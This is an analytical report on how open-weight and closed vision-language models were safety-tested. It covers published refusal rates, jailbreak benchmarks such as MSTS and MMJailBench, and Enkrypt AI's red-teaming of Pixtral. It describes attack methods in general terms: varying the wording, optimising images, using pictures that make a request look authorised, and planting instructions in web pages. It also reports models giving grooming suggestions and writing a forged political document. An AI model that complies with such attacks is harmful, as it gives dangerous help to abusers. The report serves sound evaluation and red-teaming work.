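The statement has no date, so Mistral may have made the promise before or after it released Pixtral in September 2024. But Mistral also promised to assess the models it was already hosting. Even if it made the promise after the release, it should have assessed Pixtral as long as it was still hosting the model then.

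Such an assessment would involve testing Pixtral's text. Pixtral can't create abusive images because it produces only text, but the statement's definition of child sexual exploitation material also covers text used for grooming or sexual extortion, and text that promotes sexual interest in children. A vision-language model could conceivably write such text about a photograph of a real child. Mistral acknowledges that testers can study this only within legal limits, but those limits would not prevent the company from saying whether it had run a test.

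The commitment also covers open weights less fully than hosted models. Its most concrete requirement is to assess models before hosting them on Mistral's own platforms. A broader principle, to "release and distribute" models only after evaluating them for child safety, would naturally include downloads. But several measures, such as monitoring for abuse, user reporting and a gradual launch, work only if Mistral runs the model. The company also promises to prohibit customers from using its models to further sexual harm to children. It can include this ban in the terms of its hosted service, but Pixtral's Apache licence doesn't contain one.

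### Ministral 3

Mistral's later open-weight models also accept images. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes nine of them, in sizes of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each size comes as a pretrained base model, an instruction-following model and a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. All nine use the Apache 2.0 licence, and their image encoder has the same design as Pixtral's.

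Liu and colleagues report test results for general knowledge, mathematics, coding, image understanding and conversation, but none for safety. They filtered the reasoning examples to remove poor formatting, excessive repetition and unwanted switches between languages. They also removed maths and coding problems that were invalid, incomplete, too easy or too hard. They don't mention filtering out harmful content.

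Mistral made these models by shrinking a larger one, Mistral Small 3.1, and training the smaller versions to imitate its outputs. This training could have passed on any tendency to refuse, but it would be risky to assume so without a test, because shrinking affected different abilities very differently. The 3B base model scored 89% as high as Mistral Small 3.1 on MMMU but only 45% as high on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with pictures.

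The later training stages raise similar doubts. To teach the instruction-following models which answers people prefer, the team had each model write two answers and a second, "text-based" model rank them. If the ranking model can't process images, it couldn't reliably favour a refusal when only the picture makes a request harmful. For example, if someone uploads a photograph of a neighbour's door lock and asks, "How do I open this?", the words alone give little reason to refuse.

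The reasoning models were trained from the base models, so they don't automatically inherit refusals that the instruction-following models learned. In the final training stage, the team removed the reasoning from each response before the ranking model scored it, so this stage would not directly discourage a model from working out a harmful answer in its reasoning and then declining to give it. Someone running the model at home could read that reasoning. Liu and colleagues don't report this behavior, but the possibility is a reason to test the reasoning models separately.

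### What a missing safety result can mean

A company that publishes no safety results may have run no tests, or it may have run tests and kept the results private. In either case, it may also have left some or all of the testing to deployers, the people and companies that build products on the model.

Mistral stated in Pixtral's model card that it left the guardrails to others. Its invitation to the community is much vaguer than Meta's list of duties for developers and doesn't show whether Mistral tested the model before release. Mistral's child-safety commitment included a promise to test, which makes a private test in that area somewhat more likely but doesn't establish that one took place.

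Nothing in the Qwen-VL and Qwen2-VL reports shows which of the three explanations is correct. Alibaba's researchers neither claim to have tested the models for safety nor ask deployers to do so. Wang and colleagues say they want to enhance the benefits of AI for society, which is compatible with all three.

The absence of a published result is stronger evidence that a company ran no test if companies that run such tests usually mention them. For a reader who initially puts the probability of a test at 50%, finding no mention lowers it to about 17% if companies that test mention it four times out of five, but only to about 44% if they mention it one time in five.

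The true rate is uncertain, but Mistral does keep some results private. Liu and colleagues chose the final version of their 3B reasoning model because it did better in internal human evaluations, for which they give no scores. Those evaluations measured the model's general quality, and a company may be even more reluctant to publish safety results, especially bad ones.

Researchers write technical reports mainly to explain how they built a model and how well it works, so safety results could reasonably appear elsewhere. People who download a model are more likely to look in its model card. The lack of safety results in Pixtral's card is therefore stronger evidence that Mistral ran no safety tests than their absence from a technical report would be, though it is still far from proof.

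Someone deciding whether to use one of these models has no results to rely on and should run their own tests, whether the companies left their tests unpublished or never ran any. The difference matters more to a regulator, who could ask a company for unpublished results but would need someone to carry out tests that were never run. Companies could remove much of this uncertainty by stating in each model card whether they had tested the model with harmful requests and images, even if they kept the details private.

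## How does this documentation compare with that of closed launches?

Developers of closed vision-language models have generally published more safety evidence than Meta, Alibaba or Mistral did, including refusal rates for harmful requests that include images. But some of that evidence describes a hosted service rather than the model alone, and OpenAI's most recent card covers image input only briefly.

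The best early example of a documented closed launch is GPT-4V, which added image input to GPT-4. OpenAI published the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* on 25 September 2023, exactly a year before Llama 3.2 Vision came out, so open-weight developers had a public example to follow.

### Early access and outside testers

OpenAI finished training GPT-4V in 2022 and began giving outsiders access in March 2023, six months before the launch. One early partner was Be My Eyes, which builds tools for visually impaired people. Its pilot ran until August with nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers. By September the test group had grown to 16,000 people, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

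The pilot exposed problems that a set of hostile prompts would probably have missed. The model sometimes made basic errors with great confidence, and it told one tester about a menu item that didn't exist. Testers also repeatedly asked for descriptions of faces. OpenAI had restricted answers about people to protect privacy and avoid bias, but this limited blind users' access to information that sighted people get by looking. The company planned to let the product describe faces without naming anyone.

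More than a thousand other testers used the model over three months. OpenAI checked samples of their traffic for attempts to identify people, get medical advice or solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. It then refined its tests and safeguards. A developer that plans to publish weights could do the same with a temporary hosted version. It would arguably gain more than OpenAI did, because it can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

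Outside experts also red-teamed GPT-4V. Its system card names 25 testers and red teamers and describes failures as well as successes. Medically trained testers found that the model could answer a question about a scan correctly and then get the same question wrong. The model usually refused when someone named a well-known hate group, but it sometimes praised a lesser-known group after seeing its symbol. It also gave flawed instructions for making a dangerous drug. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4V was unfit for any medical function and warned people not to use it to identify dangerous compounds or foods.

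Meta published almost nothing about what its red team found in Llama 3.2 Vision, so a hospital choosing between that model and OpenAI's would have learned much more from OpenAI's system card.

### GPT-4V's refusal rates

To test whether GPT-4V would identify people, OpenAI used public datasets of celebrities and politicians, and used photographs of employees to represent private individuals. OpenAI reports that it could steer the model to refuse these requests more than 98% of the time and reduce its accuracy at naming people to 0%. Meta published no such figures for Llama 3.2 Vision.

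Another test covered ungrounded inferences, which are conclusions the picture cannot support, such as which person in a photograph is more dangerous. After the final safety training, the model refused 100% of these requests and 97.2% of requests for illicit advice.

OpenAI also created harmful requests that depended on images, by taking existing text requests and replacing up to two words or phrases in each with images. The remaining words and the images could each be harmless on their own, so text-only tests can't cover this case. However, OpenAI built some of its training examples the same way. If it also used this method for the illicit-advice test, the 97.2% may partly reflect the model's familiarity with the format, and less familiar combinations of words and images might elicit illicit advice more often.

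A chart in the card shows refusals improving as OpenAI added safeguards. The text gives before-and-after figures only for refusal style, which OpenAI counted as correct if the refusal was concise. The rate of correct style rose from 44.4% to 72.2% for illicit advice and from 7.5% to 50% for ungrounded inferences. These figures measure how well the model phrased its refusals, which matters much less for safety than whether it refused.

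The text does not state how many requests were in each test, but the three figures for illicit advice, 97.2%, 72.2% and 44.4%, match 35, 26 and 16 out of 36 when rounded. The test may therefore have covered as few as 36 answers, though this is an inference from rounding and the real number may be larger. With 35 refusals out of 36, the true refusal rate could plausibly be as low as about 86%, which is why a developer should publish the number of requests next to the percentage.

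OpenAI also turned harmful text requests into screenshots, since a filter that reads only typed text would miss words inside a picture. It reports a 100% refusal rate on this test from combining the model's own training with a separate refusal system. OpenAI ran uploaded images through a text-recognition tool as well and checked the words it found. If OpenAI had published GPT-4V's weights, users could have left out the refusal system and the text-recognition check, so the 100% would not have applied to their copies. The 97.2% appears to describe the trained model itself and would have held until someone retrained it.

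The GPT-4V system card covers weapons in less detail. OpenAI carried over GPT-4's assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, arguing that image input did not meaningfully change the model's capabilities in these areas. Meta made much the same argument about cyber attacks a year later. Yet OpenAI's own testers found that GPT-4V could extract complex information from specialised scientific images, so the claim deserved a test. Meta did slightly better here because it ran new evaluations with images, though it kept the scores private.

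### GPT-4o and the move to speech

OpenAI's next major model to read images, GPT-4o, could also hold spoken conversations. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists more than 80 red teamers, and at least seven of their names also appear in the GPT-4V card, so some of the testers already had experience with an image-reading model.

OpenAI framed its search for new risks around speech-to-speech models, but one measure concerned images. OpenAI let people opt their images out of training, made digital fingerprints of those images and used them to remove every copy from GPT-4o's training data. This respects the images' owners but does little to stop users from misusing the model.

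### Image input in the GPT-6 Astra card

GPT-6 Astra is a far more capable closed model that OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is very long, but its section on harmful requests with images has only a few sentences and one table. OpenAI sent the model disallowed requests that combined text and images, and measured how often the answers were safe. OpenAI reports that Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did worse on hate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

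On a small test, a real decline in safety can easily fail to reach statistical significance. With 100 requests in a category, a fall from 97 safe answers to 92 would not be significant by the usual standard, even though harmful answers would have more than doubled, from three to eight.

The measure has also changed since GPT-4V. OpenAI now reports safe completions, meaning answers that do not violate its policies, whether or not the model refuses. This is a sensible goal for a product, because a helpful and harmless answer is often better than a refusal. But a model can also raise its rate by misreading harmful pictures. If it refuses 65% of harmful requests and misunderstands another 15%, its safe-completion rate could be 80%. Because the measures differ, the figures for GPT-4V and Astra can't show how much safer OpenAI's models have become.

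OpenAI has also updated its text tests more than its image tests. It replaced older tests of harmful requests with harder ones, drawn from real conversations, because recent models had come close to the maximum score. For images, it reused tests it had introduced with ChatGPT Agent, an earlier product. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the launch-day summary that also opens the system card, makes seven main points, none about image input.

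The results for text jailbreaks are much more detailed and include confidence intervals. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% of a fixed set of attacks seeking severe biological harm, while Astra refused 98.2%. The comparison exaggerates the improvement because OpenAI chose attacks designed to defeat earlier models. It still gives outsiders a specific result to examine, and half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training.

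Several outside organisations tested Astra, but OpenAI does not describe any of this work as a test of harmful requests with pictures. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, measured how often hostile instructions in web pages or files could redirect the model. It estimated that attackers with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the scenarios involved operating a computer, so they may have included screenshots. Four red-teaming companies also searched for jailbreaks and were told which layer of protection had blocked each attempt. They found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak.

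### Tests of the model without its safeguards

OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful text requests, and its own static jailbreak tests, on Astra without the hosted service's additional safeguards to check that the model's own behaviour was good enough. The Astra card's section on image tests does not specify whether the safeguards were on. Meta ran the large automated tests of Llama 3.2 Vision with filters on. Unlike OpenAI, it did not publish results for the model without filters, although readers needed them more for an open-weight release.

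For two biology tests, OpenAI also reports scores from a modified, "helpful-only" version of Astra that tries to comply with requests instead of refusing them. On one of these tests, about how coronaviruses enter cells, it scored 0.45, well below the 0.75 that OpenAI had set as an indicator of critical capability. This strengthens the inability argument, because refusals cannot explain the low score. The tests don't cover everything a determined user could do with the weights, such as adding new biological knowledge, but Meta's cards describe no comparable test for Llama 3.2 Vision or Muse Glimmer.

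Closed developers also publish more about the opposite error, refusing harmless requests. A model that refuses everything has a refusal rate of 100%, so the rate is hard to interpret alone. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a closed model from July 2026, also reports both how the model handles harmful requests and how rarely it refuses harmless ones. Meta tried to limit needless refusals in Llama 3.2 Vision but gave no figures.

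The table compares the documents. "None reported" does not mean that a developer ran no tests.

| Model | Image-specific risks tested | Safety figures for images | Outside testers | Filters during tests | Tests after modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision (open, 2024) | Identification, weapons, broad red-teaming with images | None | Experts took part; independence unclear | On in the large automated tests | None reported |
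| Qwen2-VL (open, 2024) | None reported | None | None reported | No safety tests reported | None reported |
| Pixtral 12B (open, 2024) | None reported | None | None reported | No safety tests reported | None reported |
| GPT-4V (closed, 2023) | Identification, ungrounded inferences, illicit advice, harmful text in screenshots, location, CAPTCHAs | Refusal rates from 97.2% to 100% | 25 named testers, plus early users | On for screenshots; unclear for some others | None reported |
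| GPT-6 Astra (closed, 2026) | Disallowed requests combining text and images | Safe-completion rates | Several organisations; no image-specific work described | Not specified for images; off for the main text tests | Two biology tests of a version that tries to comply |

The last column is empty for the three open-weight models. It matters more for them than for the closed models, whose weights ordinary users can't edit.

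Documentation for closed models also varies in detail. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" after reading two of Anthropic's. Outsiders also have to trust many of the figures. OpenAI notes that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched, and it corrected Astra's health scores nearly three weeks after release because of a misconfigured test. By contrast, anyone can download Llama 3.2 Vision or Pixtral and test the exact file the developer published, which partly makes up for thin documentation, but only after the release.

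### Why open-weight developers publish less

One possible reason is that smaller models add less risk. For weapons and cyber attacks, this is a good reason to test less. OpenAI skipped its most demanding biology tests for GPT-6 Luna, its fastest and cheapest current model, because Luna had scored below an older model on the standard tests.

But OpenAI ran the image-input tests on Luna. A small model can insult a person in a photograph or guess at their character, so the need to test refusals depends little on size. The argument also applies poorly to Qwen2-VL, since Alibaba presented its largest version as comparable to leading closed models.

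Even for biology, developers need to show that a model is weak enough. OpenAI uses a score of 31% on a multimodal virology test as one indicator of "High" capability, the level at which it adds stronger safeguards. Meta's open-weight Muse Glimmer scored 37.0% on VCT, which also measures practical virology knowledge. This does not put Glimmer in the "High" category, because the questions and scoring may differ and OpenAI considers several tests together. But the score suggests that a model with 30 billion parameters is no longer obviously too small to need careful assessment.

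A second explanation is that customers and regulators can hold a company such as OpenAI responsible for what its service produces, while a developer that publishes weights can more easily leave safety to the people who build on them. A company that hosts its model can also gather evidence by studying real conversations and using the difficult ones as tests.

Meta's recent releases fit this explanation. Meta wrote a separate safety report for Muse Spark when it launched the model as a hosted service, but inferred some of Glimmer's risk ratings from Muse Spark's. Since both models came from the same company, a lack of expertise cannot explain the difference. However, Glimmer is also weaker, so the comparison does not separate the effect of hosting from that of capability. Hosting a model may encourage a company to document its safety, but doesn't guarantee it. Mistral hosted Pixtral as well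 as publishing the weights, yet the model's paper and model card contain no safety results.

Developers also have very different resources. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red-teaming of Astra used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on A100 AI chips, not counting those used by the attacking models. Few companies could match that or recruit a thousand early testers. This may explain why Mistral published less than OpenAI, but it is a weak excuse for Meta and Alibaba, which are both very large.

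It also doesn't explain why there wasn't even a small test. OpenAI built one for GPT-4V by having GPT-4 choose which phrases to replace with pictures from the web, then asking people to discard poor examples. A set of harmful requests no larger than Mistral's 92-conversation benchmark would have been affordable and large enough to show whether the model rarely refused.

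## How did the released models respond to harmful requests that came with images?

Once the weights were public, outsiders could run the tests that Meta, Alibaba and Mistral had not published. Most found that open-weight models gave harmful answers to requests with images more often than the leading closed models did, but their estimates of the difference vary widely. One company reported that Pixtral did so 60 times as often, while in another test a small Qwen model did better than several hosted competitors.

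None of these testers retrained or edited the models, so the results concern the refusal training as the developers left it.

### A mean over five kinds of attack

*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced TrustGen, a platform that keeps generating new test cases instead of relying on a fixed set of prompts. One module collects raw material, for instance by using a software agent to browse the web. Another turns the material into test cases, and a third varies the context so that the result depends less on the phrasing of a single prompt. TrustGen tests image generators, text models and vision-language models in areas including truthfulness, privacy and safety.

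One safety test sends five types of jailbreak to vision-language models. The mean refusal rates attributed to it are 99.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 97.2% for GPT-4o, 79.2% for the 90B version of Llama 3.2 Vision, 61.2% for the 11B version and 48.9% for Qwen2-VL 72B. These figures are second-hand, and anyone relying on them should check them against the study's detailed results.

If these results are right, the rates for the two sizes of Llama 3.2 Vision differ by 18 percentage points, although Meta's model card describes a single safety programme for both. A developer that releases several sizes of a model should therefore report a rate for each.

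The mean also hides a large difference between types of attack. Two of the five use optimised images, whose pixels an attacker has adjusted to push a model towards a chosen answer, and excluding those two changes the mean considerably.

| Model | Mean refusal rate, all five attacks | Without optimised images | Implied rate for optimised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.2% | 95.7% | About 99% |
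| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 61.2% | 36.0% | About 99% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 48.9% | 24.3% | About 86% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two. For the 11B model, the five attacks have a mean of 61.2%, so they total 306 percentage points. The three attacks without optimised images account for 108, which leaves 198 for the two with optimised images, an average of 99% each.

The 11B model refused nearly all requests that came with an optimised image, but only about a third of the others. It trails GPT-4o by 36 points on average across all attacks, and by almost 60 points on the three simpler ones. Those three are probably a better guide to what an ordinary user could achieve, since they don't require optimising an image.

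Preparing an optimised image normally takes white-box access, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't give outsiders, so the images sent to GPT-4o and Claude were almost certainly prepared on another model. If the testers sent the same images to Llama and Qwen2-VL, and had not prepared them on either of those models, the high refusal rates show mainly that the attack failed to transfer. They don't show that Llama resists optimised images, because someone who has downloaded Llama can prepare an image on Llama itself. A tester who reports such a result needs to name the model on which the images were prepared, and should preferably leave these attacks out of the mean.

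Huang and colleagues conclude from the overall TrustGen results that some open models now come close to or even surpass the best closed ones. This can be consistent with the low refusal rates because the overall score combines safety with qualities such as truthfulness and fairness. They also found that some models are so cautious that they become less useful, a problem that can't be measured by refusal rates on harmful requests.

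### Models that were safe by accident

To separate harmful answers from mere misunderstandings, Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *MSTS*, had people read every answer.

Their test suite, published in January 2025, covers 40 hazards, including violent crime, drug sales and self-harm. For each hazard, the team wrote five short phrases and paired each with a photograph. It then turned each phrase into two prompts, a question asking for advice and a statement of intent, for a total of 400. In one prompt, the user shows the model a bottle of bleach and asks whether to drink all of it. The words are harmless without the picture, so a model can't pass by spotting a dangerous word. The team used no jailbreaks because it had in mind unsophisticated users who were either vulnerable or malicious.

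The team tested ten models in August 2024, a month before Llama 3.2 Vision and Pixtral came out. Seven had open weights, including the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL. Two people labelled each answer and agreed 97.4% of the time on whether it was safe. They counted an answer as unsafe only if it encouraged or helped with the dangerous act.

They also separated answers that were safe by design from those that were safe by accident. In the first group, the model recognised the danger and refused, objected or listed things to consider. In the second, the model had, for example, misread the picture, only described it or asked what the user meant.

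| Model | Unsafe | Safe by accident | Safe by design |
|---|---|---|---|
| xGen-MM (open) | 14.0% | 54.0% | 32.0% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B (open) | 7.3% | 53.0% | 39.7% |
| MiniCPM-2.6 (open) | 7.3% | 9.0% | 83.7% |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 1.0% | 5.5% | 93.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) | 0% | 2.5% | 97.5% |

Qwen2-VL was safe by accident more often than by design. It misunderstood the text or the image in 42.5% of cases, which was the largest source of its accidental safety. Overall, it gave unsafe answers at the same rate as MiniCPM, a Chinese open-weight model. But when the models responded to what the user was asking, about 16% of Qwen2-VL's answers were unsafe, compared with 8% of MiniCPM's.

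A model could give more unsafe answers if its developer improved the image encoder but not the safety training. If Qwen2-VL had understood every request and responded unsafely at the same 16% rate, its share of unsafe answers would have roughly doubled. This projection is rough because the requests it misread may have differed from the others. Röttger and colleagues likewise say that these open models might well become less safe as they become more capable.

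The team also rewrote all 400 prompts as plain text, for example naming the bleach instead of showing it. MiniCPM's unsafe answers fell from 7.3% to 2.5%, and its accidental safety fell from 9.0% to 2.3%. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers in 1.0% of cases with either version. Testing MiniCPM only with text would have understated its rate of unsafe answers by a factor of about three. This result weakens the case for applying text results to an image model, as Meta did for parts of its Llama 3.2 assessment, though the team did not run this comparison on Llama.

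Results also varied by language. On the advice questions, MiniCPM gave unsafe answers to 3.0% of the English prompts but 36.5% of the Hindi ones, largely because it tended to begin its Hindi answers with "yes". Its unsafe rate averaged just under 5% across the other nine languages. In Arabic, 82% of its answers were safe by accident, and many were nonsense. GPT-4o gave no unsafe answers to these questions in any of the 11 languages.

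MSTS is deliberately easy, so a good score is weak evidence that a model would resist determined attackers. The team also collected only one answer to each prompt, and a second answer might have been different.

### How much the judge matters

Reading 4,000 answers twice takes a lot of work, so most testers use another model to identify the harmful ones. Röttger and colleagues tested how well this works by using eight automated judges to label the answers that people had already labelled.

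Each judge was scored on precision, the share of flagged answers that people also considered unsafe, and recall, the share of unsafe answers that the judge flagged. GPT-4o had a recall of 91% but a precision of only 19%, so most of its flags were false alarms. Meta's guard model, Llama Guard 3 Vision, had a precision of 55% and a recall of 20%.

These two numbers determine the overall rate of unsafe answers each judge would have reported. People labelled about 181 of the 4,000 answers as unsafe. GPT-4o had a recall of 91%, so it caught about 165 of them. Those were only 19% of the answers it flagged, so it must have flagged nearly 870 in total. The same calculation for the other judges gives the following.

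| Judge | Share of the 4,000 answers labelled unsafe |
|---|---|
| People | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | About 22% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | About 6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 4.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | About 1.6% |

The answers are identical in every row, so two testers could have published rates that differ by a factor of 13 only because one used GPT-4o and the other used Llama Guard. Claude's total is right only because it missed about half of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged about the same number of safe ones.

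Judges from 2025 and 2026 are probably better, but unless a tester has checked the judge against human labels, small differences between models are hard to trust, and rates from different studies are even harder to compare. Comparing models within a single study is safer because they share a judge, though that judge may score some models' style of answering more leniently than others'.

### Qwen3-VL in January 2026

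More recently, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models with images in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*. The only one from the families discussed here is Qwen3-VL, Alibaba's third generation of vision-language models. The paper reports a safe rate, which counts both refusals and harmless answers, much like OpenAI's safe-completion rate.

The tests fall into two groups. The ordinary tests contain 4,852 harmful requests without any special trick. On these, the open-weight Qwen3-VL models gave safe answers 83.3% of the time on average, compared with 92.1% for GPT-5.2 and 82.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, both leading closed models.

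Qwen3-VL's narrow lead over Gemini depends on how the researchers averaged the results. They gave each of the four ordinary tests equal weight, although the smallest has 167 prompts and the largest has 3,785. Qwen3-VL had its best result, 98.2%, on the smallest. If every prompt counts equally, its average falls to about 80.0% and Gemini's to about 81.5%, which puts Gemini ahead. Neither way of averaging is wrong, so these averages don't clearly favor either model.

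The separate scores are more useful to a developer. Qwen3-VL did very well on a small test in which the text and the picture are each harmless but dangerous together. Its weakest result was 74.5%, on a test where the model has to connect several images. When a prompt asked for a forged contract suggesting that a political party had taken dubious foreign money, Qwen3-VL wrote a detailed one.

The other group consists of attacks that earlier researchers had published. Qwen3-VL's average safe rate on these was 78.9%, well below GPT-5.2's 97.2% but slightly above Gemini's 75.4%. Qwen3-VL gave safe answers to 89.9% of the prompts in MM-SafetyBench, an older set of attacks with manipulated images, but to only 60.6% in VLJailbreakBench, where another model had refined the picture and text over several turns.

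These prepared attacks are probably weaker than a persistent user's. Ma and colleagues left out methods that query the target repeatedly and adjust the image each time, because these methods are very slow and give unstable results. Time limits a research team testing several models much more than somebody who runs one model at home. The prepared attacks were also not always the harder test, since GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored higher on them than on the ordinary requests.

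The team's text-only tests included stronger attacks, some of which adapt over a conversation. Under 30 such attacks, only 33.4% of Qwen3-VL's answers were safe, and at least one attack succeeded for each of the 100 harmful requests. In the image test, 78.9% of its answers were safe. The difference mostly reflects the different requests and attacks used in the two tests, so it doesn't show that images make Qwen3-VL safer.

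Qwen3Guard, a guard model from the same family as Qwen3-VL, judged the responses. This could favour Qwen3-VL if the two models share blind spots. The results don't show whether it did, though Qwen3-VL did not rank first.

### Separating the wording from the picture

Tests like these can show that a model answers a harmful request, but not whether the picture was the reason. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark designed to find out. It presents each of 272 harmful goals in six ways, such as an academic question or a story, and combines each version with five kinds of picture. It gives the instructions either as typed text or as words inside an image. Wang, Huang and colleagues sent all 16,320 resulting requests to each of 16 models.

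GPT-5 graded the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a score of 4 or more counted as a successful attack. The table below lists the average success rates for some of the models and how much each rate changed when only the wording or only the kind of picture varied.

| Model | Attack success rate | Range across wordings (points) | Range across kinds of picture (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.2% | 8.8 | 0.8 |
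| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.0% | 32.1 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B (open) | 19.8% | 15.6 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.5% | 59.7 | 7.8 |
| Ministral 3 8B (open) | 51.6% | 57.2 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B (open) | 59.5% | 90.8 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-VL Plus (hosted) | 62.0% | 42.6 | 8.1 |

For every model here, the wording of the request affected the response more than the kind of picture did. Qwen2.5-VL is an extreme case, as the success rate of harmful requests varied by more than 90 points depending on the phrasing. A tester who tried only one phrasing could have concluded that the model was nearly harmless or nearly defenceless.

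Relevant images made attacks more likely to succeed. In tests by Wang and colleagues, attacks without an image succeeded 34.8% of the time. Adding a blank picture, random noise or a nature photograph raised this rate by at most 2.2 percentage points, while adding a relevant picture raised it by 8 to 13 points. Documents that appeared to authorise the request caused the largest increase, apparently because the models were more likely to comply when a picture made the user look entitled to an answer. A text-only assessment would have found most of the successful attacks but missed this weakness.

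Attacks succeeded less often on average when the instructions were inside a picture (40.6%) than when they were typed (50.7%). Misreading explains little of the difference, because excluding the instructions that the models misunderstood (4.1% of those in pictures and 0.4% of the typed ones) still gives success rates of 42.3% and 50.9%. In MSTS, by contrast, misunderstanding accounted for much of the apparent safety of some models from 2024. Better image reading may have reduced the problem since then, but the two studies used different models and very different prompts.

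Mistral's paper on Ministral 3 contains no safety scores, and these results partly fill that gap. Attacks on the 8B model succeeded about half the time overall and 67% of the time when the goal was cyber abuse. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B was much harder to attack than the company's Qwen2.5-VL 7B, and it did better than Gemini 3 Flash and several other hosted models. But attacks on Qwen3-VL Plus, which users reach through a hosted service, succeeded three times as often as attacks on the 8B version, so the family name "Qwen3-VL" is evidently not enough to identify which model was tested.

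GPT-5 was both the judge and the model with the lowest success rate. It may have judged its own answers leniently, but only extreme leniency would explain a gap of 50 points or more between it and the weaker models.

### Enkrypt AI's test of Pixtral

MSTS and MMJailBench did not include Pixtral. Its best-known safety result comes from a company report, Enkrypt AI's *Multimodal Mistral Red Teaming Report* (2025), which covers Pixtral 12B and the larger Pixtral Large. The company wrote 500 prompts about the sexual exploitation of children and 200 about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and converted each into a text-image pair. Both models produced only text, and people helped review the answers.

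Averaged over the two models, 68% of all prompts and 90% of the weapons prompts produced harmful content. In the published examples, both Pixtral models mentioned prevention or illegality when answering a prompt about grooming a child, but still gave detailed suggestions.

These absolute rates are very high and are the strongest evidence in the report, but their meaning depends on what the reviewers counted. For the child-safety prompts, they looked for "implicit compliance, suggestive language, or failure to disengage", a much lower threshold for failure than in MSTS. An answer could fail without containing anything a criminal could use. That may be reasonable for this subject, where a model has little reason to continue, but it means the rate can't be compared with most others. For weapons, the reviewers considered quality, relevance and possible policy violations. These criteria don't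 test whether the instructions would work, as a chemist's review would, so a confident but useless answer about a nerve agent could have counted as a success.

Enkrypt AI tested hosted models rather than downloaded files, using Mistral's platform for Pixtral 12B and Amazon Bedrock for Pixtral Large. Pixtral has no moderation of its own, but either host could have added filters. Any such filters failed to stop most of the harmful answers, and a downloaded copy would presumably do no better. If there were no filters, the results should be close to those for a download. The attack success rate is therefore more likely to understate than to overstate the risk from a downloaded copy. Confirming this would require repeating the test on the downloadable files, because a host can add instructions or run a slightly different version.

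### The ratios, and the baseline behind them

Most of the publicity was about a comparison with closed models. In its press release of 8 May 2025, Enkrypt AI (2025) claims that the Pixtral models were 60 times more likely than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce text related to child sexual exploitation, and 18 to 40 times more likely to produce dangerous information about weapons.

A ratio like this depends heavily on the safer model's rate. For example, model A might give harmful answers to 300 of 500 requests (60%), while model B almost never does.

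| Harmful answers from model B, out of 500 | Model B's rate | How many times worse model A looks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 300 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 150 |
| 5 | 1% | 60 |
| 10 | 2% | 30 |
| 150 | 30% | 2 |

Model A is equally dangerous in every row. The ratio can fall from 300 to 150 if a reviewer relabels one answer from model B, and it is undefined if model B gives no harmful answers.

Chance could also change the ratio substantially. By a standard calculation, five harmful answers out of 500 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.3%. Even if model A's rate of 60% were exactly right, the true ratio could be as low as 26 or as high as about 180. The gap also looks much smaller when acceptable answers are compared instead. Model A gives an acceptable answer 40% of the time and model B 99% of the time, so model B is about two and a half times as likely to respond acceptably.

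The published averages allow a rough estimate of Enkrypt AI's baseline. If the 68% covers all 700 prompts equally, Pixtral's child-safety rate was about 59%. If it is the plain average of the two tests, the rate was 46%. Dividing either rate by 60 gives about 0.8% to 1% for the closed models, or four or five harmful answers out of 500. For weapons, dividing a rate of 90% by 18 gives 10 harmful answers out of 200, and dividing it by 40 gives four or five. The gap between "18 times" and "40 times" could therefore reflect a difference of about half a dozen answers.

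These are only estimates, since they use averages over both Pixtral models. The report's summary and findings are also inconsistent with each other. The summary applies the factor of 60 to both models, while the findings apply it to Pixtral Large. The factor for weapons is 40 in the summary and 18 in the findings. The summary also names Claude 3 Sonnet in places where the findings name Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much newer model.

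Pixtral answered 90% of weapons prompts with harmful content, so its safeguards are weak regardless of how GPT-4o performs. But the 60-fold ratio mostly reflects how rarely the closed models failed, and the absolute rates would be more useful to a buyer or regulator.

### Enkrypt AI's interests, and the replies

Enkrypt AI benefits if readers are alarmed, because it sells protection against the problems it describes. Its *Multimodal Mistral Safety Report* (2025), the download page for the study, also advertises services for detecting, removing and monitoring AI risks, and invites visitors to book a demonstration. The study's recommendations include continuous red-teaming, guardrails and real-time monitoring, which closely match those services.

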